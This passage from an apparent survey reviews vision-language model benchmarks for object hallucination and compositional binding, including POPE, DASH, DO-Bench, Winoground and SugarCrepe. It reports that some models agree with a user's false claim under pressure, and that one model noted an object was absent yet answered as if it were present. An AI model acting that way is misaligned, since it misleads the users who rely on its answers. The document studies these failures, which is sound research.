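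*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) describes several other faults in CHAIR. Matching exact words requires hand-written rules, for example to stop the "baby" in "baby elephant" from counting as a person. Longer captions also tend to score worse on $\text{CHAIR}_s$. If each object a model names has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an error and a caption with fifteen has a 54% chance, although $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is about 5% for both. A model can improve both scores by naming only the most obvious objects, so Geigle and colleagues also report the share of marked objects each caption mentions.

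Most generative models train on data derived from COCO, so their COCO scores probably overstate how well they do on other images. Geigle and colleagues tested their own models with a version of CHAIR that matches phrases by meaning. They found that $\text{CHAIR}_i$ was 3% to 5% on COCO and 12% to 17% on Objects365, whose images the models had not trained on. Objects365 has 365 categories, more than COCO, so part of the increase may come from counting more of the words in each caption.

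### Yes-or-no questions

POPE, which Yifan Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the problem of caption length by asking "Is there a fork in the image?" It uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that people marked and three about objects they didn't. It comes in three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- **Random:** any categories that nobody marked in the picture.
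- **Popular:** the categories that are most common in the dataset but unmarked in this picture.
- **Adversarial:** the unmarked categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a fork when there is a plate.

Each version has 1,500 questions whose answer is "yes" and 1,500 whose answer is "no". A model that always says "yes" gets the first 1,500 right and the rest wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is also 50%, and its recall, the share of present objects it reports, is 100%. POPE's main score, F1, combines the two:

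$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.5\times1}{0.5+1}=0.67$$

A model that correctly answers 60% of the questions whose answer is "yes" and 60% of those whose answer is "no" has an F1 of 60%. That is lower than the F1 of a model that ignores the picture and always says "yes", even though the first model is more accurate. Researchers therefore also report how often a model says "yes" to detect a bias toward that answer.

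Comparing a model's results on the three versions is more informative than a single score. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 generative models on all three. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO wrongly answered "yes" for 107 of the 1,500 absent objects in the random version, 319 in the popular version and 506 in the adversarial version. The paper found that at most 9.5% of the adversarial "no" labels, about 143, were wrong or debatable, which is too few to explain the increase. The model was more likely to report an absent object when the object was common or fitted the scene.

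### Correcting POPE's labels

Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on a label of "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Of the original "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. The original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people in the background. Ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

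RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. This changed the ranking considerably, as these averages over the three versions show:

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) |
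| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) |

Most of the wrong labels were "yes", so the original benchmark rewarded models for reporting objects that weren't there. The models that rose in this table said "yes" less often than the ones that fell. All 17 models also originally scored within 4.4 points of each other, so a few bad labels could reorder them.

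Many of the models were already right more than 90% of the time on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to tell the models apart. Better labels don't fix this, because they don't make the questions harder.

### Searching the web for pictures that mislead a model

POPE covers 80 kinds of object in 500 pictures. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, instead searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, for pictures that made a model report one of 380 kinds of object when it was absent. Checking every picture for every object would take too long, so their automatic search works in steps:

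1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a model about the object, without mentioning the object itself.
2. An image generator makes a picture from each description. The search then adjusts the generator's input $C$ to make the resulting picture $g(C)$ more misleading.
3. For each generated picture, the search finds 20 similar real ones. It keeps those in which the tested model reports the object but a separate object detector gives it a confidence below 0.1.
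4. It looks for up to 50 more pictures similar to each one it kept, removes near-duplicates, repeats the check and groups the results into clusters.

The second step minimises

$$L=-\log p_{\text{model}}\big(\text{"Yes"}\mid g(C)\big)-\log\Big(1-p_{\text{detector}}\big(\text{object}\mid g(C)\big)\Big)$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to answer "yes". The second rises if the detector finds the object, which keeps the generator from drawing the object. A simpler version of DASH skips this step and searches with the written descriptions. For three models, the two versions together found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters.

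Some of the associations make sense, such as PaliGemma's reports of a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides without one. Others are harder to explain, such as its reports of a sausage in pictures of baobab trees. These clusters are more informative about grounding than an error rate, because they identify image content that is enough to produce a "yes" when the object is absent. They don't show that PaliGemma would ignore a ptarmigan's pixels if the bird were there.

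The object detector could have missed real objects, so Augustin and colleagues checked ten of PaliGemma's pictures by hand for each of the 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of these pictures and ambiguous in 7.8%. They also checked PaliGemma's 137 apparent false alarms in POPE by hand and found the object present in 25.5% and ambiguous in 22.6%, so nearly half of these apparent errors were doubtful.

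For a harder benchmark, DASH-B, they took pictures that had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each one. This left 1,341 pictures covering 70 kinds of object, to which Augustin and colleagues added an equal number that clearly showed the object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | DASH-B, all | DASH-B, object present | DASH-B, object absent | POPE, object absent |
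|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.3 | 95.7 | 77.0 | 92.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 75.1 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 95.8 |
| Ovis2-8B | 71.4 | 98.0 | 44.8 | 94.9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 68.9 | 96.8 | 40.9 | 97.3 |

GPT-4o-mini gave valid answers to only 77.5% of the POPE questions, so its POPE figure is less reliable. The DASH-B error rates don't estimate how often these models would invent objects in ordinary use, because the pictures were chosen for having misled other models. Overall accuracy also hides a bias towards "yes". LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, one of the three models used in the search, scored 53.7% overall, with 96.9% accuracy on questions about objects that were present and 10.4% on questions about absent ones. Augustin and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of those two rates, which was 18.7% for this model and would be zero for a model that always said "yes".

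### Weak evidence and misleading prompts

Other benchmarks test more than whether an object is present. AMBER covers several kinds of hallucination, including errors about attributes and relations, and scores answers automatically without a language model as judge. HallusionBench covers errors caused by the language prior and by visual illusions. The object-presence part of AMBER is now fairly easy. In Augustin and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, PaliGemma scored 93.2% on it, compared with 56.4% on DASH-B.

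Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to identify why a model gets an object wrong. For *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 124 scenes, each containing an object that doesn't belong there. They then edited out an object that people would expect to see. In a kitchen, for example, the unexpected object might be a saxophone and the missing one a kettle. Five experts checked every picture and edit.

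Each scene has ten questions. Four are about the unexpected object and four are about the missing one. Within each set of four, the first prompt is neutral and the other three put growing pressure on the model to answer wrongly. For the saxophone, those three would begin "I suspect", "I believe" and "I am certain" that there is no saxophone in the image. The remaining two questions repeat the neutral prompt about the unexpected object with a cropped picture. One crop keeps the object and its immediate surroundings, and the other shows little except the object.

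PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average percentage of present objects that the model denies in the two crops. PriorRobust measures resistance to the prompts. For each object, the benchmark plots the error rate against the four levels of pressure and divides the area under the curve by the maximum possible area. If a model denies the saxophone in 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% of cases, the resulting share is 28.3%. If it reports the missing kettle in 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%, the share is 16.7%. PriorRobust is 100 minus the average of the two shares, or 77.5.

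| Model | Accuracy (%) | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7 | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP and GPT-5.2 have similar PerceptionAbility, but InstructBLIP agrees with the false statement in the prompt far more often. But PerceptionAbility doesn't count false alarms, so a model that always said "yes" would score 100. Its PriorRobust would be 50, and its accuracy would be 60% because six of the ten questions are about the object that is present. LLaVA-1.5 scores lower than that on both PriorRobust and accuracy because it so often agrees with the false statement.

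The two scores separate causes less cleanly than their names imply. PriorRobust mostly measures whether a model gives in to a user's claim, not whether it guesses a kettle because the room is a kitchen. Cropping makes the saxophone easier to recognise but also removes the kitchen that made it unlikely, so either change could explain a corrected answer. The pictures are also mostly synthetic, although Wang, Chen and colleagues found the same trends on 50 real photographs.

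### Questions that assume an absent object

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024) used questions that assume an absent object is present, such as "Where is the clock in the image?" for pictures without a clock. Models that could correctly deny an object's presence when asked directly sometimes described its position when asked where it was.

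Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, combined this kind of question with objects that look alike. For each of 258 COCO photographs, they paired an object in the picture with a similar one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They then asked ten models four questions about each picture, and tested five of the models again with written reasoning before the answer. The averages cover all 15 sets of results:

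| What the question tests | Example | Correct reply | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present object | Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.4% |
| Absent look-alike | Is the magazine in the image? | No | 77.8% |
| False premise about an unrelated object | Is the television in the upper or lower half? | There is no television | 72.8% |
| False premise about a look-alike | Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | There is no magazine | 43.5% |

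In a manual check of a sample, 41 of 43 labels for present objects and 113 of 114 for absent ones were valid. In 95.5% of 200 cases, people agreed with the language model that graded the replies. A second grading model, from a different company, regraded only the answers given without written reasoning. Its grades showed a drop of 28.0 points between the two kinds of false premise, close to the 29.3 in the table.

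Written reasoning made models less likely to reject the false premise that a look-alike was the object in question. In the five models that Wang, Cui and colleagues tested with and without written reasoning, average accuracy on these questions was 60.9% without it and 40.2% with it. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors concerned look-alikes that the same models had correctly rejected when asked directly. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the picture contained no licence plate but that it had to answer anyway, then treated a nearby sign as the plate. Better perception alone would not have prevented this error, because the model had already recognised that the plate was absent.

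A wrong answer can still be based on the right part of the image. If a model is asked where the magazine is and gives the position of a newspaper when there is no magazine, it may have located the newspaper correctly and interpreted "magazine" as referring to it. In 50 pairs of questions, attention to the real object remained high while the model answered the false-premise question. This is consistent with that explanation, but attention alone cannot confirm it.

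### Current frontier models

The strongest models now answer most simple visual questions correctly, but not every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and picture questions that people find easy, about half a year after collecting the first examples. The questions are grouped into sets of four variations on one task. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variations. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

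Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks. The exam tests abilities such as counting and identifying colours, so the 73% is not a rate of object hallucination. Kelly and colleagues selected starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, which makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions.

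Questions that require repeated looking are much harder than questions about whether an object is present, so a model can reliably detect dogs and still miscount them. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, the best of six frontier models, solved 9 of 85 problems (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The tasks included counting connected regions, which requires keeping track of what one has already looked at. Newer models have come out since, but in November *HumanSightBench* (2026) still found consistent failures on a set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

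### Whether training with boxes helps

If models hallucinate objects because they don't connect words to image regions, teaching them that connection should reduce hallucination. Geigle and colleagues tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without data for two tasks that link text to image regions. In one, the model gave the bounding box for a described object or described the contents of a given box. In the other, it wrote captions with a box after each object it named.

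The training had little or no effect on invented objects in ordinary captions. For the version built on the language model Vicuna, adding both tasks changed $\text{CHAIR}_i$ from 3.68% to 3.64% on COCO and from 12.44% to 12.60% on Objects365. Some other versions improved slightly and some got worse. Adding the caption task to the box task did make the models better at drawing boxes. On RefCOCO, the share of the Vicuna version's boxes that overlapped the correct one by at least half rose from 61.9% to 73.7%.

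Results on POPE-style questions were mixed. With the box task, the Llama-3 version improved from 65.6% to 71.7% on adversarial questions about Objects365 pictures, but fell from 83.1% to 76.1% on random ones. Both sets contain the same questions about present objects, so this pattern suggests the model had become more inclined to say "no", which would raise accuracy on plausible but absent objects and lower it on present ones.

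Making the trained models include boxes in their captions reduced $\text{CHAIR}_i$ on Objects365 by at most 2.4 points, and the captions also mentioned fewer objects. A box did not guarantee that the object existed. One model described and boxed a woman in a painting that contained no woman. Another box correctly enclosed a rhinoceros, but the caption called it an elephant.

Geigle and colleagues used small models and limited training data, so they could not rule out a benefit at larger scale. Training directly on the error has had a clearer effect. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on pictures from their search and pictures that did contain the objects. Its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, with gains on both present and absent objects, while its POPE accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.4%.

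### A correct answer from the wrong evidence

A model could do well on much of POPE by recognising the type of room and saying "yes" to whatever usually belongs there. It would find most of the forks in kitchens and reject most random absent objects, such as an elephant. It would fail on adversarial questions, which are about absent objects that the room suggests, and on DO-Bench's questions about unexpected objects. High scores on these harder questions are therefore evidence that a model isn't guessing from the scene alone.

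These benchmarks still don't show which pixels led to each correct "yes". In the masking experiment described earlier, models usually kept reporting an object after researchers blacked out its pixels. A good score is evidence that a model is usually right about which objects are present, at least in pictures like the ones tested.

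## Benchmarks for compositional errors

A model can correctly name every object in a photograph and still confuse which one is red or who is chasing whom. Benchmarks for compositional errors pair a correct caption with a wrong one that mentions nearly the same things. The best of them use the same words in both captions, in a different order, so a model can't tell the captions apart just by recognising the objects.

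### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, assembled 400 items by hand. Each has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores how well each image fits each caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for image $i$ and caption $j$, the correct pairs are $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$, and an item counts towards three results:

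- **Text score:** the model prefers the right caption for both images, so $s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$.
- **Image score:** it prefers the right image for both captions, so $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$.
- **Group score:** it does both.

A model that scores image-caption pairs at random meets the text-score criterion a quarter of the time, and the image-score criterion equally often. The group score requires both correct pairs to outscore both wrong pairs. Only one of the six ways to choose the top two of four scores meets this requirement, so a random model succeeds 1/6 of the time.

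None of the models tested in 2022 beat chance on the group score. The best, VinVL, reached 14.5%, while crowd workers reached 85.5%. CLIP had a text score of 30.8%, an image score of 10.5% and a group score of 8.0%.

Models can score below chance because a fixed preference for one image is worse than guessing. If a model scores image 1 higher than image 2 whatever the caption, it fails the image score every time. Thrush and colleagues suspected that models had such a preference on items whose two images come from the same photo series, with the same people and background. Most models had a group score of zero on those items.

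Many items also test something other than word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) tagged the extra difficulties across all 400 items. In 38 items, the answer depends on something small, blurred or hidden in the background, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. Another 56 have unusual images, and 50 have awkward or misspelled captions. Some need outside knowledge, such as that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear isn't. In 46 items, at least one caption fits both images or doesn't quite fit either, so the right match is clear only to someone who sees both pairs together. Other items are too easy because the swap changes an idiom or a compound word ("fishing for compliments"), so the two captions are about different things.

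Only 171 items received no tag. The models did badly on those too, so the tagged difficulties don't fully explain their low scores. However, a single Winoground score measures binding together with perception of fine visual detail and general knowledge.

### ARO and the bag of words

With 400 items, Winoground is also too small to show which relations a model gets wrong. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a much larger benchmark with more than 50,000 tests. Most show a photograph with a correct caption and one whose words have been swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the correct caption in 63% of the relation tests and 62% of the attribute tests, while random guessing would score 50% on both. BLIP, which processes image and text jointly, reached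 88% on attributes but only 56% on relations expressed by verbs.

In other tests, a model must pick the original caption over four scrambled versions of it, so chance is 20%. CLIP picked the original 46% of the time for COCO photographs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that vision-language models often treat a caption as a "bag of words", ignoring the order of its words.

To find out why earlier tests had missed this, they scrambled the captions in standard retrieval benchmarks, where a model must find the right caption for an image among thousands. Most models lost little accuracy, because the words alone usually identify the caption. Few other photographs, for example, have a caption containing both "horse" and "grass", so a model seldom needs word order. Contrastive training has the same weakness, as explained earlier. To address it, they proposed NegCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP on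 swapped captions. This raised CLIP's accuracy to 81% on relations, 71% on attributes and 86% on the scrambled COCO captions.

### Solving the test without the image

A reader can reject a caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on ARO and similar benchmarks. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher score beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

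A model can't pass a Winoground test by ignoring the images and choosing the more sensible caption. Each test has two images with different correct captions, and a text-only model prefers the same caption for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. ARO has only one image per test, so a text-only model can often choose the correct caption by preferring sensible sentences.

SugarCrepe keeps the one-image format and repairs the captions in three steps:

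1. ChatGPT rewrites a correct COCO caption into a fluent, plausible wrong one by replacing, swapping or adding something.
2. People discard rewrites that still fit the image.
3. An algorithm balances what is left, so that the right caption is no more plausible or grammatical than the wrong one on the whole.

For the third step, Hsieh and colleagues measured the gap in plausibility and grammar between the two captions of each pair. If the right caption scores higher by some margin in 80 pairs, and the wrong caption scores higher by the same margin in 30, the algorithm keeps 30 of each. On the 7,512 tests that remained, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%. The balancing removes only the clues that these two models can detect, so a different text model might still detect others.

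### Why training on wrong captions helped less than it seemed

Hsieh and colleagues then retested the NegCLIP approach by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO with one type of wrong caption at a time. They compared the results with CLIP fine-tuned on COCO without wrong captions. The "old-style" tests below use wrong captions made by the same rules as those in training. All figures are percentages of correct choices.

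| Wrong captions in training | Old-style test of the same type | SugarCrepe: replace | SugarCrepe: swap | SugarCrepe: add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | see next rows | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| Replaced words | 94.5 (77.1 without) | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Swapped words | 94.5 (68.8 without) | 85.5 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated | 99.5 (61.2 without) | 85.0 | 70.3 | 85.8 |

The last row shows the clearest case. Training on negated captions raised the model's score on negated captions from 61.2% to nearly perfect, but changed its SugarCrepe scores by about half a point at most. In the old-style test, the word "no" or "not" identifies the wrong caption, so a model can learn to score such captions lower without learning anything about the image. Training on swapped captions did raise the score on SugarCrepe's swaps by about five points, but people get 99.5% of those right.

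SugarCrepe++ tests for another shortcut. It adds a second correct caption that describes the same image in different words, and a model passes only if both correct captions outscore the wrong one. Chance is therefore one third. A model that has merely learned to penalise edited-looking sentences may penalise the paraphrase as well. Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, compared several fine-tuned versions of CLIP:

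| Model | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.2 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| NegCLIP | 83.6 | 65.0 | 42.4 |
| CE-CLIP | 86.0 | 55.7 | 40.7 |
| READ-CLIP | 87.0 | 69.8 | 43.9 |

CE-CLIP, which also trains on hard wrong captions, gained almost 13 points on SugarCrepe but lost more than four on SugarCrepe++. Its training made it better at rejecting wrong captions but worse at accepting correct ones with unfamiliar wording. READ-CLIP, Kwon and colleagues' own model, is also trained to pull the vectors of paraphrases together, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

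WhatsUp, in the last column, tests spatial relations with captions that differ only in a word or phrase such as "on" or "to the left of". None of the methods changed the WhatsUp score by more than three points. Very little of what these models learned from the wrong captions carried over to spatial relations.

### The group matching score

All these results depend on how the benchmark turns scores into passes. In October 2025, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argued that Winoground's group score understates what models can do. Their group matching score considers the two ways of assigning the captions to the images, one each, and passes an item if the correct assignment has the higher total:

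$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$$

Here is an invented item that fails the old score and passes the new one:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | **0.30** | 0.25 |
| Image 2 | 0.34 | **0.32** |

For image 2, the model scores the wrong caption higher than the correct one (0.34 to 0.32), so the item fails the text score and therefore the group score. But the correct pairs' scores add up to 0.62 and the wrong pairs' to 0.59, so the item passes the group matching score.

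Comparing the totals isolates the effect of pairing a particular image with a particular caption. Moving everything to one side gives $s_{11}+s_{22}-s_{12}-s_{21}$, the four-term pattern behind the Shapley interactions described earlier, in which any general bias toward one image or one caption cancels. In the example, the model scores image 2 higher for both captions, which hides a small but correct sensitivity to which caption goes with which image.

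On Winoground, GPT-4.1 scores 69.75 under the old metric and 91.38 under the new one. Zhu and colleagues call this the first result to surpass the human estimate of 85.5, but the comparison isn't valid.

The first is the chance level, which rises from 1/6 to 1/2 because a random choice between two possible assignments is right half the time. The table shows each score rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

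| | Group score | Rescaled | Group matching score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | −11% | 60.00 | 20% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | −8% | 67.00 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 64% | 91.38 | 83% |
| People | 85.50 | 83% | no figure | |

After rescaling, GPT-4.1 on the new score is level with people on the old one.

People would also do better on the new score, since any item that passes the old score passes the new one too. The crowd workers' task was also harder than "human performance" suggests. They saw one image and one caption at a time and answered yes or no, and the score for each image-caption pair was the share who said yes. All ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images of one item, and because of that tie the item fails the old group score. More of them accepted the right image than the wrong one for the other caption, so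 the same answers would pass the new group matching score.

The rise from 64% to 83% is still meaningful, because GPT-4.1's scores contain more correct information about the pairings than the old score reflected, and SigLIP's contain some where the old score showed none. But the new score depends on each caption fitting exactly one of the two images, and on someone having already grouped the right two images and two captions. A system that checks a single caption against a single photograph has no such help, and would choose the wrong caption if given only image 2 from the example.

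Zhu and colleagues tested how much a benchmark's ready-made groups of images and captions matter by matching all of its images to all of its captions at once. SigLIP-B16's score fell from 67.0% to 44.4% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 39.6% on MMVP-VLM, a set built around pairs of images that CLIP confuses. It stayed at 88.0% on ColorSwap, which swaps the colours of objects.

Test-Time Matching also trains the model on the test, without showing it the answers. The model matches every group, keeps the matches with the widest margins, fine-tunes on them as if they were correct, and repeats the process with a lower threshold. This raised SigLIP-B16 from 67.0% to 72.5% on Winoground and from 81.5% to 89.4% on MMVP-VLM. On WhatsUp, it produced relative gains of up to 85.7%. Each WhatsUp test has one image and the old and new scores are identical, so a more lenient score can't explain those gains.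 But they were measured after the model had adapted to the test images, so they are weak evidence of how the original model would have judged them.

### Adding objects, attributes and relations one at a time

When a model picks the wrong caption, it may have failed to recognise something, or recognised it but lost track of it in a long sentence. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues separated these two failures in *Where Does Composition Break?* (September 2026). They took photographs whose objects, attributes and relations had been listed by people, and built captions by adding one of these at a time, up to twelve.

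For each detail they made two tests with the same error. If the error turns a sofa into a chair, one test compares "There is a sofa in the image" with "There is a chair in the image", and the other makes the same change inside the full caption. Accuracy on the short captions is called recognition. The integration gap is the share of it that the model loses in the full caption:

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\text{accuracy in full captions}}{\text{accuracy in short captions}}$$

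A model that is right 80% of the time on short captions and 76% on full ones has a gap of 5%. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | SugarCrepe | Recognition | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0 | 69.5 | 2.3 |
| NegCLIP | 85.0 | 72.8 | 3.0 |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0 | 72.6 | 3.7 |
| MACCO | 84.7 | 70.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3 | 86.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7 | 89.8 | 0.2 |

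(The SugarCrepe column isn't comparable with Kwon and colleagues' figures, which put plain CLIP at 73.2%.)

NegCLIP and MACCO, another fine-tuned CLIP, have almost the same SugarCrepe score for different reasons. NegCLIP recognises more details in short captions, but its accuracy drops more when those details appear in full captions. MACCO recognises only slightly more than CLIP, but its accuracy hardly drops at all. CE-CLIP has the highest SugarCrepe score of the fine-tuned versions and the largest drop. For every model here, the drop is small compared with the recognition errors. CLIP gets about 30% of the short captions wrong, and its accuracy falls by less than two further points when the same details are put into full captions.

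A second experiment used four wrong captions per image, all with errors of one type, and used regression to estimate how accuracy changed with the number of objects, attributes and relations. More attributes made attribute errors harder to spot, and more objects did the same for object errors. Adding details of a different type from the error had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it. The generative models lost much less accuracy than the contrastive ones when objects were added, but they still lost accuracy when attributes were added.

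The test behind that last result can't show a failure of binding, in which the model mixes up which attribute belongs to which object, because Gandhi and colleagues excluded any replacement that was already listed in the scene. If the wrong caption calls the sofa white, for example, nothing in the annotations is white. A model could pass every test in the study by detecting only which words suit the photograph, without tracking what belongs to what.

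### Which tests are nearly solved

Overall scores on SugarCrepe are close to the ceiling. The four open generative models that Gandhi and colleagues tested scored between 91.3% and 94.7%, and people score about 99%. But only 912 of the 7,512 tests swap two things, and these tests matter most for binding. The others introduce something that the image doesn't show. If every test counts equally, a model that got all the others right and guessed on the swaps would score 94%. In 2023 swaps were the hardest type for CLIP models of every size, and a high average alone doesn't show that this has changed.

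ColorSwap requires binding, and GPT-4.1 scored 91.1% on it under the old group score. It scored 69.8% on Winoground and 68.2% on MMVP-VLM. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-4.1's release in April 2025, so these scores are better read as a minimum for frontier models than as their current level. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 because they needed answer probabilities, which GPT-5 did not provide at the time.

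Small open models have also improved considerably on Winoground. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports a group score of 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The score rose to 66.0% when the model first received a list of the relations in the caption and picked out those it judged relevant to the image. It fell to 22.3%, not far above chance, when the subjects and objects in the captions were masked, but was still 43.0% when they were swapped. If the swap turns one caption into the other, a model that binds correctly should reverse its choice and fail, so a high score on those pairs would suggest poor binding. But many Winoground captions differ in some other way, and the 43.0% figure combines both kinds of pair.

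Differences of a few points between papers mean little, because generative models have no single score for how well a caption matches an image. *COCO-Tree* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2025) tried three ways of getting one from LLaVA-1.5-7B and reported Winoground group scores of 17.5%, 27.5% and 29.3%. The highest came from asking the model about the caption and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers.

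### What a correct choice shows about binding

A pure bag-of-words model gives "a blue cube and a red ball" and "a red cube and a blue ball" the same score for any image. Neither this model nor one that ignores the image can pass Winoground's text score on such a pair. Consistent success on these items is therefore good evidence that a model's choice depends on how the words are combined and on a corresponding difference between the images. Success on items where the captions differ by a replaced or added word gives no such evidence, because a model can succeed by spotting a word that doesn't fit.

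A model that matches Winoground's captions to the right images may not be relying on the objects the captions name. The images are ordinary photographs, and most pairs differ in far more than the relation in the caption. One example contrasts a tree in a shopping cart with a shopping cart in a tree. If the first photograph shows a car park and the second a wood, a model could match them to their captions from the surroundings, without working out what is inside what. Pairs from the same photo series remove most of these background clues, but Winoground has only 31 of them.

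The scores also contain no information about location. Thrush and colleagues examined maps of how strongly ViLT, one of the better models of 2022, aligns each word with each part of the image. In one example, the map highlighted a brown dog just as strongly for "white dog" as for "brown dog". This suggests that the adjective had little effect on the alignment, but such maps don't establish what the match score relied on.

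Editing the image would be a more direct test. If a researcher swaps the colours of the cube and the ball without changing any other pixels, and the model switches to the other caption, its choice depended on the pixels of those two objects.

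## What models say they saw: stated regions, reasoning traces and missing images

The easiest way to find out which part of a picture a generative model used is to ask it. Many models can draw a box around the object they are describing, and most will explain an answer in words. Asking requires no access to the model's internals, so it can also be done on closed models. But the box or explanation is also model output and may not match how the model reached its answer.

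### Boxes and points

Most generative models write a box as text. Asked for "the dog on the left", a model might reply with 120, 340, 410 and 805, which are the left, top, right and bottom edges of a box on a scale from 0 to 999. A point needs only two numbers. The model predicts the digits much as it predicts words.

Researchers test whether models can locate objects by using referring expressions, phrases that pick out one object in a photograph. The best-known tests are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which all use COCO photographs. According to the survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), RefCOCO has short phrases that often mention position ("giraffe on left"). RefCOCO+ bans location words, so its phrases describe appearance ("giraffe with lowered head"), and RefCOCOg has longer descriptions. A model's box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the human-drawn box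 is at least 0.5. A later test, Ref-L4, corrects labelling mistakes in all three. *Chain-of-Caption* (2026) reports that Ref-L4 descriptions average about 24 words, compared with fewer than four in RefCOCO.

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ReferFlow*, give recent scores, in percent. The last row is their own model, which specialises in drawing boxes.

| Model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-L4 | Ref-Adv | GroundingME |
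|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 87.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 | 85.4 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 90.4 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 85.5 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.5 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.2 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| ReferFlow-2B | 94.6 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 94.3 | 67.7 | 43.0 |

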